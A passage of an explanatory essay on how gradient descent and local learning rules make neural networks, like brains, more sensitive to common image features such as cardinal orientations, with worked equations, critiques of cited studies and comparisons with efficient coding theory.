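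How much the bias grows with depth also depends partly on the test. When Henderson and Serences used fine stripes instead of filtered photographs, many first-layer units preferred the cardinals, and the proportion hardly changed in later layers. Units in the early layers respond to very small regions of the image, so the coarser filtered photographs may have hidden their bias. These curves are therefore a poor basis for matching a network's layers to successive areas of the brain.

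### A dip at the most common angles

Henderson and Serences found that Fisher information in the deeper layers of VGG-16 peaked about 5 degrees to either side of horizontal and vertical and dipped at those orientations themselves, whereas human discrimination generally has a single maximum at each. The dip follows from how the units are tuned. A unit's response hardly changes around its preferred angle and changes fastest on the flanks of its tuning curve. If many narrowly tuned units prefer exactly vertical, small changes in angle will be easiest to detect from their activity a few degrees from vertical.

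The dip is also a problem for the efficient coding account, which predicts the most information at the most common angle. Henderson and Serences suggest that a network trained to recognise objects may be better suited to detecting common orientations than to measuring them precisely. But they note that experiments on people usually test fewer, more widely spaced angles, and that noise later in the brain could blur two nearby peaks into one. A human experiment with finely spaced angles around vertical could help settle whether networks and people really differ.

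The bias appeared early in training. Information already peaked near the cardinals after 50,000 of the 400,000 training steps, before the network's accuracy had levelled off, though some peaks were up to 15 degrees off. The bias index was generally highest at about 100,000 steps and then declined, while the peaks moved closer to the most common angles.

This decline is relevant to a criticism by Jeon and colleagues, who argue that the match between frequency and sensitivity fades when a network without a bottleneck trains to completion. Their criticism concerns a simpler model that Benjamin and colleagues trained to reproduce its input, which it can do perfectly only by treating every feature equally. Image classifiers do not have to treat every feature equally, and the fully trained networks in Henderson and Serences's study still had a clear bias, as did the pretrained VGG-16.

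### Other models and other features

Later work has extended the finding to other models, with mixed results. *Beyond ℓ₁ sparse coding in V1* (2023) examined models explicitly designed to represent each image with as few active units as possible. With all four algorithms it compared, more units preferred vertical than any other orientation, and those units had the narrowest tuning. The models were not trained to recognize objects, so an orientation bias can arise without that task.

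Jeon and colleagues' network, trained mostly on near-cardinal stripes, also fits the pattern, since the square root of its Fisher information peaked at the cardinal orientations. But the network had to compress each 1,024-pixel image into five numbers. Efficient coding theory assumes this kind of hard limit, so the network's bias could come from the limit as well as from the course of learning.

There is still little evidence that transformers show the same pattern. Bahador (2025), in *Vision Transformers Exhibit Human-Like Biases*, adapted a pretrained vision transformer to estimate the angles of lines in 50,000 synthetic images. Its errors were smallest for horizontal lines at 180 degrees, whatever the lines' length, width or colour, and Bahador interprets this as an oblique effect. But training used targets from −1 to 1 to represent angles from 0 to 360 degrees, which put 180 degrees in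 the middle. A model whose estimates shift towards the middle of its range when angles are hard to judge would also make its smallest errors there. Retraining with the scale shifted by 90 degrees would distinguish the two explanations.

The results of a test with whole objects are harder to reconcile with the original finding. Bauer, Yizhar and Spitzer (2025), in *Orientation Bias and Abstraction in Working Memory*, showed rotated pictures of everyday objects to eight vision models, two of them transformers. They measured how similar each model's responses were for every pair of orientations, and compared the results with the patterns expected if orientations were represented evenly, drawn towards the cardinals or pushed away from them. The models' representations were drawn towards the cardinals, whereas forty people who reproduced the orientations of some of the objects from memory made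 errors away from them.

If responses bunch together near the cardinals, small rotations there should change them less, which is the opposite of high sensitivity. The comparison with people is indirect because it matches activity patterns in a model with people's reports from memory. Bauer and colleagues also found a stronger bias in the models when they compared views of the same object than when they compared different objects, so the bias seems to depend partly on the object. The two original studies tested only orientation and hue, and a match found with simple stripes may not carry over to objects. None of these extensions shows whether language models have a similar bias towards frequent words or numbers.

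A network's sensitivities can also match natural image statistics for reasons unrelated to learning. In a doctoral thesis, Pirovano reports that image networks are most sensitive to images whose balance of coarse and fine detail resembles that of natural scenes, but attributes this peak to the networks' architecture rather than their training. Experiments that test new models and features therefore need the same controls as the original experiments, especially an untrained network and a set of altered training images.

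### What the networks can show about animals

The rotated-image experiments show that experience alone can give a network an orientation bias, but not that animals acquire theirs in the same way. Henderson and Serences cite evidence that the surplus of neurons preferring cardinal orientations grows with age in monkeys, as we would expect if the bias came from experience. But they also describe evidence against this explanation. Cats raised in complete darkness can have a larger surplus than cats raised normally, and in mice and ferrets the preference for cardinals may be strongest early in development and weaken as the animals gain visual experience.

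The decline in VGG-16 during later training looks similar, but the network had almost no bias before training, whereas the dark-reared cats had theirs without having seen anything. Natural selection may have supplied this inborn part, or it may come from anatomy unrelated to image statistics. For example, horizontal and vertical also have special status in the organs of balance and the muscles that move the eyes.

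The experiments with altered photographs also don't show why frequency affects a network. Horizontal and vertical edges might be the most informative about what an object is, as well as the most common. Rotating every photograph changes the common and the informative orientations together, and shifting every hue does the same for colours, so neither control can separate the two explanations. To separate them, Benjamin and colleagues ran a different experiment with simpler images and deliberately unreliable labels.

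## How gradient descent comes to favour common features

The effect of frequency is easiest to isolate in a task whose perfect solution treats every feature equally, such as reconstruction, where the network reproduces its input as its output. A network with a single layer of weights can solve this task exactly by passing every feature through at full strength. If it is more sensitive to common features during training, the difference must therefore come from learning. Benjamin and colleagues analysed this case in linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers, and then extended the argument to tasks with labels.

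### A network that copies its input

Suppose the inputs are small image patches with the average patch subtracted. Each patch is a mixture of principal components, and component i contributes an amount xᵢ that varies from patch to patch with variance vᵢ. The network multiplies xᵢ by a gain sᵢ, which starts at 0 and should end at 1. Its error on that component is (1 − sᵢ)xᵢ. If the loss is half the average squared error, the component adds ½vᵢ(1 − sᵢ)² to the loss, and the slope of this term is −vᵢ(1 − sᵢ). Gradient descent moves against the slope, so the gain grows at the rate

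dsᵢ/dt = vᵢ(1 − sᵢ)

Here t is the number of training steps times the learning rate, and the steps are small enough to treat as continuous. The variance appears because a component that varies widely causes larger errors, which make the slope steeper. Principal components are uncorrelated, so an error in one has no effect on the average gradient for another, and each gain follows its own curve:

sᵢ(t) = 1 − exp(−vᵢt)

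If component i increases by a small amount, the output changes by sᵢ times that amount. The network's sensitivity to the component is therefore sᵢ².

If two components have variances of 1 and 0.25, each gain is at first roughly its variance times t, so the first gain is four times the second and the ratio of sensitivities is 16. At t = 2, the gains are 0.86 and 0.39, and the ratio has fallen to about 4.8. At t = 10, the gains are almost 1 and 0.92, and the ratio is 1.2. With unlimited training, both gains reach 1 and the preference disappears.

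Benjamin and colleagues call the quantity that sets the rate a standard deviation, but it is a variance, because they define it as an eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance matrix. The difference affects the size of the predicted bias. In this example, the standard deviations are 1 and 0.5, so if they set the rates, the ratio of sensitivities would start at 4 instead of 16.

To check the theory, the group trained linear networks to reconstruct more than 100,000 greyscale patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Every layer had one unit per pixel, so the networks had no bottleneck. They learned the components in order of variance, as the equations predict.

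Orientation is not itself a principal component, but the result extends to it. Tilting a pattern slightly changes the amounts of many components at once, and the network's sensitivity to the tilt is

D(θ) = Σᵢ sᵢ²(dxᵢ/dθ)²

Each term is the sensitivity to one component times the squared rate at which that component changes with the angle. The network is most sensitive to tilt at angles where a small rotation mainly changes components it has already learned.

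### Why depth produces a plateau

The gains in a one-layer network grow fastest at the start. Adding a second layer changes the shape of the growth curves, even though two linear layers can compute only what one can. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this case for small initial weights already aligned with the directions to be learned.

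In a two-layer network, the gain for a component is the product of a first-layer weight a and a second-layer weight b. As in the earlier example of backpropagation, the slope for each weight contains the other weight as a factor. For the reconstruction task, this gives

da/dt = v·b(1 − ab) and db/dt = v·a(1 − ab)

If the two weights start out equal, their product s = ab obeys

ds/dt = 2v·s(1 − s)

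The new factor s makes the gain grow in proportion to its own size while it is tiny. This growth is exponential but starts from almost nothing, so the loss hardly changes at first. Growth is fastest at a gain of one half and then slows as the error shrinks, so the gain follows an S-shaped (sigmoidal) curve. Small initial weights are close to zero weights, which are a saddle point, where every slope is zero although a lower loss is available nearby. A one-layer network has no such point in this model, as *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (2026) notes, so it has no initial plateau.

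Depth can greatly increase the temporary preference for the stronger component. The table uses the same two variances, and the two-layer network starts with a gain of 0.001 for both components.

| Time t | Ratio of sensitivities, one layer | Ratio of sensitivities, two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | 16 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.8 | about 365 |
| 6 | 1.6 | about 2,500 |
| 10 | 1.2 | about 60 |
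| 20 | 1.01 | 1.1 |

At t = 6, the two-layer network has almost finished learning the first component and has barely begun learning the second. The first reaches half strength at about t = 3.5 and the second at about t = 13.8. In a network with N layers of weights, the factor s in the growth rate becomes s^(2(N−1)/N). The exponent is 0 for one layer, 1 for two and 4/3 for three, and it approaches 2 as layers are added. A larger exponent makes each component's strength rise more abruptly.

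Saxe and colleagues derived their result for a general task, with inputs whitened so that every direction has the same variance. Differences in learning speed then come only from how strongly an input direction correlates with an output direction. The time to learn such a pairing is roughly inversely proportional to the strength of its correlation. In reconstruction, the output is the input, so this strength is the input variance.

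Their equations also approximated the learning curves of linear networks that started with small random weights, which are not lined up in advance, and of a tanh network. The test task had 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features. Saxe and colleagues cautioned that the agreement with the tanh network probably depended on the task. Tanh units are almost linear when their inputs are small, so the theory should describe such networks best early in training.

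### When frequency and variance differ

The derivation concerns variance, whereas the human and network data concern how often a feature occurs. The two are closely related for a feature that is either present (1) or absent (0), which has variance p(1 − p) if it is present with probability p. A feature present in 1% of images has a variance of 0.0099, almost the same as its frequency. The variance peaks at 0.25 for a feature present half the time, then falls to 0.09 for one present in 90% of images and to zero for one that is always present.

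A feature that is always present therefore gets no advantage from being common. Benjamin and colleagues point out that this makes sense for an efficient code, since observing something certain provides no information. The result depends on subtracting the average from the inputs. Without that step or an adjustable constant to absorb the average, the rate would depend on the average squared value, p, and the network would learn the constant feature fastest.

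The difference between frequency and variance hardly matters for narrow ranges of orientation. If 60 ranges are about equally common and each patch contains one of them, each has a frequency of 0.0167 and a variance of 0.0164. Early in the training of a one-layer network, the square root of sensitivity is proportional to variance, so for these ranges it is nearly proportional to frequency. This resembles efficient coding's square-root law, which describes a finished code, but the proportionality in the network is temporary.

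Features in real images also vary in strength, so a rare feature can have a higher variance than a common one. A feature with a strength of 1 in 20% of patches has a variance of 0.16, but one with a strength of 3 in 5% of patches has a variance of about 0.43. Gradient descent learns the rarer feature faster here, which we could not predict from frequency alone. An experiment could test this prediction by varying how often an orientation appears and how strong its contrast is.

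"Frequency" can also mean how rapidly something varies. The spatial frequency of a pattern is how closely its stripes are packed, and mathematicians describe a function that changes rapidly as having high frequency. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) shows that large networks learn slowly varying functions much sooner than rapidly varying ones, a preference for smoothness called spectral bias. In natural images, the coarse patterns also have the most variance, so spectral bias and the preference for common features usually favour the same patterns. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks change during training, suggests that the underlying bias may be towards patterns that occur disproportionately often. In natural data, this bias would look like a preference for simplicity.

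### Two ways to be common in a task with labels

Labels complicate the argument because a network also has a reason to prefer useful features. Consider a one-layer network that predicts a numerical label from several uncorrelated features, with averages subtracted. Let cᵢ be the covariance between feature i and the label. Gradient descent changes the feature's weight at the rate cᵢ − vᵢwᵢ, and a weight that starts at zero follows

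wᵢ(t) = (cᵢ/vᵢ)(1 − exp(−vᵢt))

A feature's variance, vᵢ, affects both how fast the network learns its weight and the weight's final value, cᵢ/vᵢ. Whether the network ends up favouring the common feature depends on how the covariance, cᵢ, changes with the variance.

Suppose first that two features are either present or absent, and each raises the label by 1 when present. The common feature appears in half the examples and the rare one in a tenth, so their variances are 0.25 and 0.09. Because each feature's effect is 1, its covariance with the label equals its variance, and both final weights are 1. At t = 4, the common feature's weight is 0.63 and the rare feature's is 0.30, so the network is about 4.4 times as sensitive to the common one. By t = 40, the weights are almost 1 and 0.97. As in reconstruction, the network learns the rare feature later but to the same final strength.

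Now suppose that two features have the same correlation with the label, 0.6, but variances of 1 and 0.25. Let the label have a variance of 1. The features' standard deviations are 1 and 0.5, so their covariances with the label are 0.6 and 0.3, and their final weights are 0.6 and 1.2. At t = 1, the larger feature has the larger weight, 0.38 against 0.27, but the order reverses at about t = 2.4. A fully trained network is twice as sensitive to the smaller feature, because a smaller change in that feature corresponds to the same change in the label.

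Benjamin and colleagues state that if two features have equal correlation with the labels, a network will learn to use the higher-variance one first. That is true of the features just described. But if the two have equal covariance with the labels, say 0.3 each, their weights start to grow at the same speed. The higher-variance feature gets close to its final weight sooner, but only because that weight is lower (0.3 against 1.2), and it never has the larger weight. In tasks with labels, then, higher variance alone doesn't guarantee greater sensitivity, even early in training.

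In classification, how common a class is also affects how quickly a network learns it. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer and the ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative values with zero. They assumed that every example in a class is identical and that the two classes activate separate hidden units. The time needed to reach a given confidence in a class is then roughly inversely proportional to the product of the class's share of the examples and the size of its input. If 90% of examples belong to one class and the inputs are equally large, the other class takes about nine times as long. These assumptions are very restrictive, but they yield an exact S-shaped learning curve in a nonlinear network.

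The same paper describes gradient starvation, in which the most common features prevent a network from learning rarer ones that are equally informative. In classification, the gradient from an example shrinks as the network becomes more confident about it. Some examples may contain both a common and a rare feature, either of which is enough to identify the class. Once the network has learned to use the common feature, these examples do little to teach it the rare one. Gradient starvation could therefore preserve a bias long after accuracy has stopped improving. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that uneven sensitivity in adults could have a similar cause, even if their perceptual learning has ended.

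### Separating frequency from information

In the experiment with unreliable labels, Benjamin and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks to sort striped images of 64 by 64 pixels into 60 orientation bins, each 3 degrees wide. The stripes' position was random, so no image repeated. They measured the first layer's sensitivity to orientation throughout training.

They began by varying one factor at a time. The network became more sensitive to orientations with more reliable labels when all orientations were equally common, and to more common orientations when all labels were correct. The uneven distribution of orientations was the single-peaked one from the earlier example of an efficient code, in which the most common angle is three times as frequent as the rarest.

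In the critical condition, the researchers made the labels of common orientations less reliable, so that frequency times information per label was the same for every orientation. Each label is a list of 60 numbers, with a 1 for the correct bin and 0 for the rest, and they added noise by randomly replacing the 1 with a 0. If σ is the probability of keeping the 1, they took each label to carry 1 − H(σ) bits of information, where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability. For example, if labels at the rarest angle are noise-free and carry 1 bit each, those at the most common angle should carry a third of a bit. That requires a σ of about 0.83, so roughly one label in six loses its 1.

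The network still became more sensitive to the common orientations. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that gradient descent favours frequent features more than any advantage in information would explain. They add that a feature must carry some information about the labels, because the network doesn't learn irrelevant features, however common they are.

How convincing this is depends on which form of cross-entropy loss was used. If the loss treats each bin as a separate yes-or-no question, deleting a label gives the network a wrong answer, and the measure of information suits this kind of noise. If the loss is the form usually used to choose one category out of many, an example with no correct category has a loss of zero and teaches the network nothing. Deleting one in six of the common labels would then only reduce the threefold difference in frequency to about 2.5, so a preference for common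 orientations would be unsurprising. Repeating the experiment with labels randomly reassigned instead of deleted would avoid this problem. The size of the effect across repeated runs is also uncertain because the group showed results from single networks, as they did for their image classifiers.

### Small initial weights and unfinished training

The reconstruction argument holds only if training stops before every gain reaches 1. This is realistic for images, because the variances of their principal components fall steeply, roughly as a power law. In a one-layer network, a component with a thousandth of the largest variance takes a thousand times as long to reach a given gain. A network can therefore eliminate most of its error and still be almost insensitive to the weakest components. At several points during training, Benjamin and colleagues calculated the smallest change in spatial frequency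 that their linear network could signal. Above a certain spatial frequency, this threshold increased linearly with frequency, as adult human thresholds do.

Weight decay can make the preference permanent. With a decay rate of μ, the one-layer network's gain for a component of variance v settles at v/(v + μ) instead of 1. If μ is 0.01, a component with a variance of 1 ends with a gain of 0.99, but one with a variance of 0.01 ends with only 0.5. Jeon and colleagues' criticism that the match between frequency and sensitivity fades with complete training therefore applies to reconstruction without decay or any other lasting limit. Decay in the image classifiers was weak, though, and Benjamin and colleagues doubt that such regularisation explains what those networks learn.

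The deep linear result also requires small initial weights, so the group made those of its linear networks 100 times smaller than the software's default. Theorists call learning from small initial weights the rich regime, because the hidden layers develop new representations. In the lazy regime, the initial weights are large relative to the changes needed to learn the task, so the hidden layers' representations stay nearly the same and the network learns mostly by adjusting how it reads them out.

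Suppose the first-layer weight a in the two-weight network starts at 10 and the second-layer weight b at 0, so the initial gain is still zero. Saxe and colleagues showed that a² − b² stays constant during learning, so when the gain reaches 1, b is about 0.1 and a is about 10.0005. The gain follows a simple exponential without a plateau, as in a one-layer network, and a higher-variance component still reaches its target sooner. The output therefore temporarily favours the common component. The hidden representation favours neither component, because its sensitivity to each is a², which stays at about 100.

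In larger lazy networks, the order of learning depends on the network's kernel, which measures how much an adjustment that changes the output for one input also changes it for another. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) explains that the modes of the initial kernel determine the network's inductive bias. The kernel of a one-layer linear network compares the inputs directly, so its modes are the principal components. In other networks, the modes can be very different, and a feature's variance in the pixels no longer determines how soon the network learns it. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that sensitivity could come to match frequency in this regime too, but they did not derive this result.

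The trained image classifiers were probably not in a purely lazy regime, because their hidden layers had a clear orientation bias that untrained networks lacked or showed only weakly. This bias also increased with depth. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) offers a possible reason. In a very wide linear network with random weights, every layer initially preserves the similarities between inputs. The first step of gradient descent then adds information about the targets, favouring the parts that line up with strong directions in the input. The coefficient on this added information grows with depth, from 1 in the first layer to 5 in the second and 14 in the third. This result describes a single step in a linear network, so it can only suggest why the deeper layers of an image classifier change more.

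Randomness in training could also affect sensitivity. Two sources are the random choice of examples for each batch and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Benjamin and colleagues used very large batches in their linear experiments to reduce the randomness from choosing examples. Only VGG16 among their three image classifiers had used dropout, so dropout can't explain the pattern in all three.

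### How much carries over to nonlinear networks

Recent theory finds some of the same behaviour in nonlinear networks when the initial weights are small, even though these networks have no fixed set of principal components to learn one at a time. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, show that a large network can temporarily behave like a smaller one. The network stays near a saddle point while it computes something that needs few units, then escapes and starts using another unit. They find such stages in fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks.

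But the cause of the stages differs between architectures. In two-layer linear networks, including convolutional ones, the data determine the order, because weights grow fastest along the direction in which inputs and outputs correlate most strongly. In a simplified form of self-attention, the mechanism by which transformers combine information across positions, the stages come from random differences between the units' initial weights. A plateau in an attention model's learning curve is therefore not evidence that the model is learning features in order of frequency.

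In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) calculate how long the first plateau lasts in deep networks with smooth nonlinearities and a single output. The time is inversely proportional to Γ, the overall strength of the correlation between the inputs and the target. It also depends on how many layers start with small weights. The time is proportional to log(1/ε) if two layers start at a scale of ε, and to 1/ε if three do. For ε = 0.01, these factors are about 4.6 and 100.

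Their results also show that when the target combines several nonlinear features, a network with a single output begins to learn them all together rather than one by one. The input covariance helps set the features' relative weights in advance, so a high-variance direction can receive more weight during this first escape without having a separate learning stage.

Two other analyses support the idea that features build up gradually. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes two-layer networks in which units slowly turn towards a useful feature and then grow rapidly, and predicts the order in which units do this. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that one pattern of weights in the deeper layers dominates the best direction for leaving the initial saddle point. In layer ℓ, the strongest pattern exceeds every other by a factor of at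 least ℓ^(1/4), which is only a factor of two in the sixteenth layer.

*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) provides the closest link to natural images. It describes an image as a sum of waves. Their amplitudes determine how pairs of pixels vary together, while their phases, or positions, carry the information about edges. The researchers trained a two-layer network to distinguish patches of cotton from patches of lace, then tested it on images whose phases they had swapped between the two classes. At first, the network did as well on the swapped images as on the originals, so it must have been relying on amplitudes. Later, as it learned to use the phases, it did worse on the swapped images than on the originals.

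Ricci and colleagues then constructed a task in which the two classes differed only in their phases. If the inputs have N pixels and equal variance in every direction, a simple network needs more than about N³ examples to begin detecting the difference. If the amplitudes fall off as a power law, as in natural images, it can need little more than a multiple of N. The amplitudes make learning much faster even though they provide no information about the class. This supports the conclusion of the label-noise experiment that input statistics can affect what a network learns independently of their value for the task. But here uneven variance helps the network learn a subtle feature, so its effect is more complicated than a preference for whatever varies most.

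All these theories assume gradient descent, and a different way of updating the weights can remove the preference. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares gradient descent with an idealised version of Muon, a training method that rescales each update to be equally large in every direction. In deep linear networks, the idealised version learns all the components at the same time instead of from strongest to weakest. In the one-layer reconstruction task, every gain would grow at the same speed, and the ratio of sensitivities would stay at 1, even with variances of 1 and 0.25.

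## What the shared bias reveals about the learning rule

Brains are more sensitive to common features than to rare ones, and gradient descent produces the same pattern in networks that have no shortage of units or energy, so brains may learn by something like gradient descent. This is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how strongly rival explanations also predict the pattern.

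A hypothetical example shows how much the alternatives matter. Suppose a neuroscientist initially gives gradient-like learning a 20% chance, and thinks it would produce the match between frequency and sensitivity with a probability of 0.9. If the alternatives together would produce the match with a probability of only 0.3, observing it should raise her estimate to 43%. If they would produce it with a probability of 0.8, her estimate should rise only to 22%.

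### How secure the premises are

The evidence that brains show the match is strongest for orientation. *Do early neural correlates of visual consciousness show the oblique effect?* lists the oblique effect in cats, monkeys, rabbits, pigeons, goldfish, rats, squirrels and octopuses. It also reports that neither the optics of the eye nor the spacing of its light-sensitive cells contributes much, which suggests that the effect arises after the retina. This helps the argument, because a bias caused by the eye's optics would not be evidence about learning. However, octopuses have no visual cortex, so a single cause for the whole list would have to be very general. Gradual learning is general enough, but so is natural selection among animals that all live with gravity and a horizon. The human effect also seems to be partly inborn, which leaves less for any learning rule to explain.

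The premise about gradient descent holds under certain conditions, chiefly that learning stops before the network has mastered the rare features. Benjamin and colleagues arrived at it from the broader idea that any gradual learning process can learn only so much at a time, so an effective one should learn the important things first, and that common features are easier to learn from limited experience. They chose gradient descent as a simple process of this kind. But if the broader idea is right, many other gradual learning rules should produce the match as well.

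### Scarce resources or unfinished learning

Efficient coding attributes the match to scarce resources. Benjamin and colleagues call noise, energy use and a shortage of neurons explicit limits, because they cap how good a code can ever be. Incomplete learning is an implicit limit, which matters less as experience accumulates.

The spiking network of Koren and colleagues explicitly limits energy use through its loss, which is the error in representing the stimulus plus a constant times the energy used in firing. A neuron fires only if the spike would lower this total. Koren and colleagues derived the connections mathematically instead of training them. Efficient coding can therefore identify the best code for a given energy limit without specifying how a brain would find it.

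A single measurement may not separate the two explanations, because a network tested early in training can show the pattern that efficient coding predicts. If one of two fairly rare features is three times as common as the other, an efficient code that follows the square-root law has nine times as much Fisher information about the more common feature, for as long as the frequencies stay the same. A one-layer network that learns to reconstruct its input also starts with a sensitivity ratio of about nine, but its ratio falls towards one as training continues.

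Development should be more informative, because it shows how the ratio changes. Researchers have often explained children's improving perception by assuming that internal noise falls while the code stays optimal. Benjamin and colleagues argue that noise need not fall, since learning alone would improve sensitivity and keep it matched to the environment. Measuring thresholds cannot distinguish these explanations, because doubling the slope of a neuron's response raises Fisher information as much as cutting its noise variance to a quarter. Benjamin and colleagues cite experiments in which practice strengthened the neural signal, which fits their view. But the signal could also grow stronger because the brain assigns more neurons to the task, which efficient coding allows.

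The oblique effect grows from childhood into adulthood, which the simplest versions of efficient coding and unfinished learning don't predict. If the code were optimal at every age and the frequencies of orientations stayed the same, the relative advantage of cardinal orientations should stay the same too. If children learned like a one-layer network, it should shrink. Efficient coding could explain the growth if children needed years to estimate the frequencies. Unfinished learning could explain it if the brain learned like a network with two or more layers, in which the advantage for common features first grows and then shrinks, and adults were still in the early part of that curve. The developmental evidence therefore doesn't clearly favour either explanation.

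### Have adults finished learning?

If unfinished learning explains why adults' sensitivity is uneven, adults must still have room to improve, and they do, at least with practice. *Improved fidelity of orientation perception* describes an experiment in which ten people practised judging the tilt of a pattern at one orientation for five days. Their average threshold fell from 3.96 to 2.39 degrees, which corresponds to 2.7 times as much Fisher information. *The what and why of perceptual asymmetries in the visual domain* recounts studies by Karim and Kojima in which practice improved vernier acuity (the ability to see that two lines are slightly out of alignment) at both cardinal and oblique orientations. Ordinary experience had therefore not brought people to their limit even at the cardinal orientations, which they see best.

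A supporter of efficient coding can reply that practice makes one orientation temporarily common, so the visual system moves resources towards it. Discrimination should then get worse at other orientations. Suppose an observer's resources allow 90 just-noticeable steps across 180 degrees, each 2 degrees wide. If practice halves the width of the steps over a range of 20 degrees, that range takes up 20 steps instead of 10. This leaves 70 steps for the other 160 degrees, so their average width rises to about 2.3 degrees. If practice instead continues unfinished learning, discrimination elsewhere need not get worse. Improvement in orientation discrimination is known to be specific to the practised orientation, but this doesn't show whether discrimination gets worse elsewhere. To detect that loss, an experimenter would have to measure a rise of about 14% in thresholds at unpractised orientations.

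Benjamin and colleagues suggest that learning remains unfinished after decades of looking at the world because of gradient starvation. A simple case shows how strong this effect can be. In a common form of two-class training, the gradient from each example is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the strength of the evidence the network already has for the correct class. With no evidence (m = 0), this factor is 0.5. Once a common feature has raised m to 5, it is about 0.007. The network then learns a rare feature in the same examples about 75 times more slowly than at the start, and that feature could stay weak for a very long time.

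This reply is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a learner that has stalled for decades looks much like one that has reached a permanent limit. The two should differ when a new task requires fine judgements about a neglected feature. The stalled learner's errors return, the gradient grows again, and learning should resume without a loss elsewhere. The practice experiments show that learning resumes, but not whether it causes a loss elsewhere.

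### A code that stays uneven after training

Jeon and colleagues argue that the match fades with complete training. They based this criticism on the published work rather than on a new comparison of networks with and without a bottleneck. The criticism applies to reconstruction without a lasting limit, but the fully trained image classifiers kept their bias.

Jeon and colleagues wanted a network whose structure would make its code efficient. They trained three parts together. An encoder turns each striped patch into a code of five numbers, and a generator turns a code back into a patch. A discriminator receives either a training patch with the encoder's code for it, or a randomly drawn code with the patch the generator made from it. The discriminator learns to tell the two kinds of pair apart, while the encoder and generator learn to make them indistinguishable and to minimise the difference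 between each patch and its reconstruction.

This contest pushes the encoder's codes towards the distribution of the random ones, which is uniform. Suppose the code were a single number z that increases with the angle θ. If the codes are evenly spread, the share of patches between two angles must equal the share of the code's range between their codes. The slope dz/dθ is therefore proportional to the frequency p(θ). Sensitivity is the square of this slope, so the square root of sensitivity is proportional to frequency, which is the law that efficient coding predicts. The actual network's code has five numbers and the network must also handle noisy patches, so this argument shows which way the contest pushes the codes but does not guarantee the exact law.

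After Jeon and colleagues trained the network on 20,000 synthetic patches, the square root of the encoder's Fisher information resembled the curve they had fitted to the orientation frequencies in the training set. When they fitted a Bayesian observer to the reconstructions, its fitted precision rose steadily as the patches became cleaner, as we would expect if the network relied less on its prior.

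The comparison with people was only qualitative. Jeon and colleagues trained all three parts with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, so the result is not evidence against gradient descent. Explicit limits and gradient-based learning can operate in the same system.

### Hebb's rule, and Oja's correction

Another objection to the inference is that brains might acquire the match through local rules, without any signal about the whole network's errors. In Hebb's rule, a connection from input xᵢ changes by ηyxᵢ, where y is the receiving neuron's output and η is the learning rate. If the neuron adds up its weighted inputs, the weight along each principal component grows exponentially at a rate given by that component's variance, according to course slides from MIT. Hebb's rule therefore already favors high-variance components, but it also makes the weights grow without limit.

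Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, started from a common remedy, which is to rescale the weights after each Hebbian step so that the sum of their squares stays at 1. Rescaling is not local, because it requires adding up all the weights. But when the learning rate is small, Oja showed that the combined step is almost the same as

Δwᵢ = ηy(xᵢ − ywᵢ)

The update to each connection now depends only on its own input, its own weight and the neuron's output. The term −ηy²wᵢ shrinks the weight toward zero, and does so faster when the neuron responds more strongly.

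For example, suppose a neuron has weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and receives inputs of 2 and 1. Its output is 2. With a learning rate of 0.05, Hebb's rule raises the weights to 0.8 and 0.9, which increases the length of the weight vector from 1 to 1.2. Oja's rule changes the weights to 0.68 and 0.74, so the weight on the stronger input rises, the other falls, and the length stays close to 1.

Over many examples, the statistics of the inputs determine which weight wins. Let the two inputs be uncorrelated features with variances of 1 and 0.25, and again start with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, which favour the weaker feature. Averaged over the inputs, Oja's rule becomes

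dw₁/dt = w₁(1 − S) and dw₂/dt = w₂(0.25 − S)

where S = w₁² + 0.25w₂² is the variance of the neuron's output. S appears in both equations, so it cancels from the ratio w₁/w₂, which grows as exp(0.75t). By t = 2, the weights are about 0.96 and 0.29. By t = 4, they are about 0.998 and 0.07. The neuron has turned towards the direction of greatest variance despite starting with a preference for the other one, and Oja proved that this happens from almost any starting point. The direction need not be a single input. If two inputs have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6, they vary most when they rise and fall together, and the neuron ends up with equal weights on both.

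So a local rule with no target and no error signal also favours strong features, but not in quite the same pattern as gradient descent. In the reconstruction network, the ratio of sensitivities falls towards one with training, whereas for Oja's neuron it rises without limit as the neuron loses its sensitivity to the weaker feature. In a brain area with many neurons, something would have to stop them all from learning the same component. The MIT slides describe one way to do this: find the first component, remove it from the data and apply the rule again to the remainder. If there are as many neurons as components, the area ends up equally sensitive to every component. If there are fewer, it is equally sensitive to the strongest components and insensitive to the rest. Neither result is the smooth relation between frequency and sensitivity that thresholds show, so Oja's rule by itself explains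 the preference for strong features better than the exact match.

Oja also appealed to a shortage of resources to justify the normalisation, supposing that a neuron's synapses compete for something scarce, such as receptor molecules, membrane area or energy. This makes his rule a local learning rule with an explicit limit, so evidence for such a limit would not count against it.

### A visual hierarchy without backpropagation

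Vision requires much more than finding one direction in a set of inputs, so the objection would be much weaker if local statistics could produce only simple features. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) tested whether local statistics can also produce complex features in an eleven-layer network. Each layer first applies nine fixed filters. Eight respond to edges at different orientations, and the ninth keeps the coarse structure. The layer then combines the filters' outputs using learned weights. To set these weights, Passi and colleagues passed photographs through the network as far as that layer, calculated the principal components of the activity there and kept the strongest ones before moving on to the next layer. The procedure uses no labels and never sends an error backwards.

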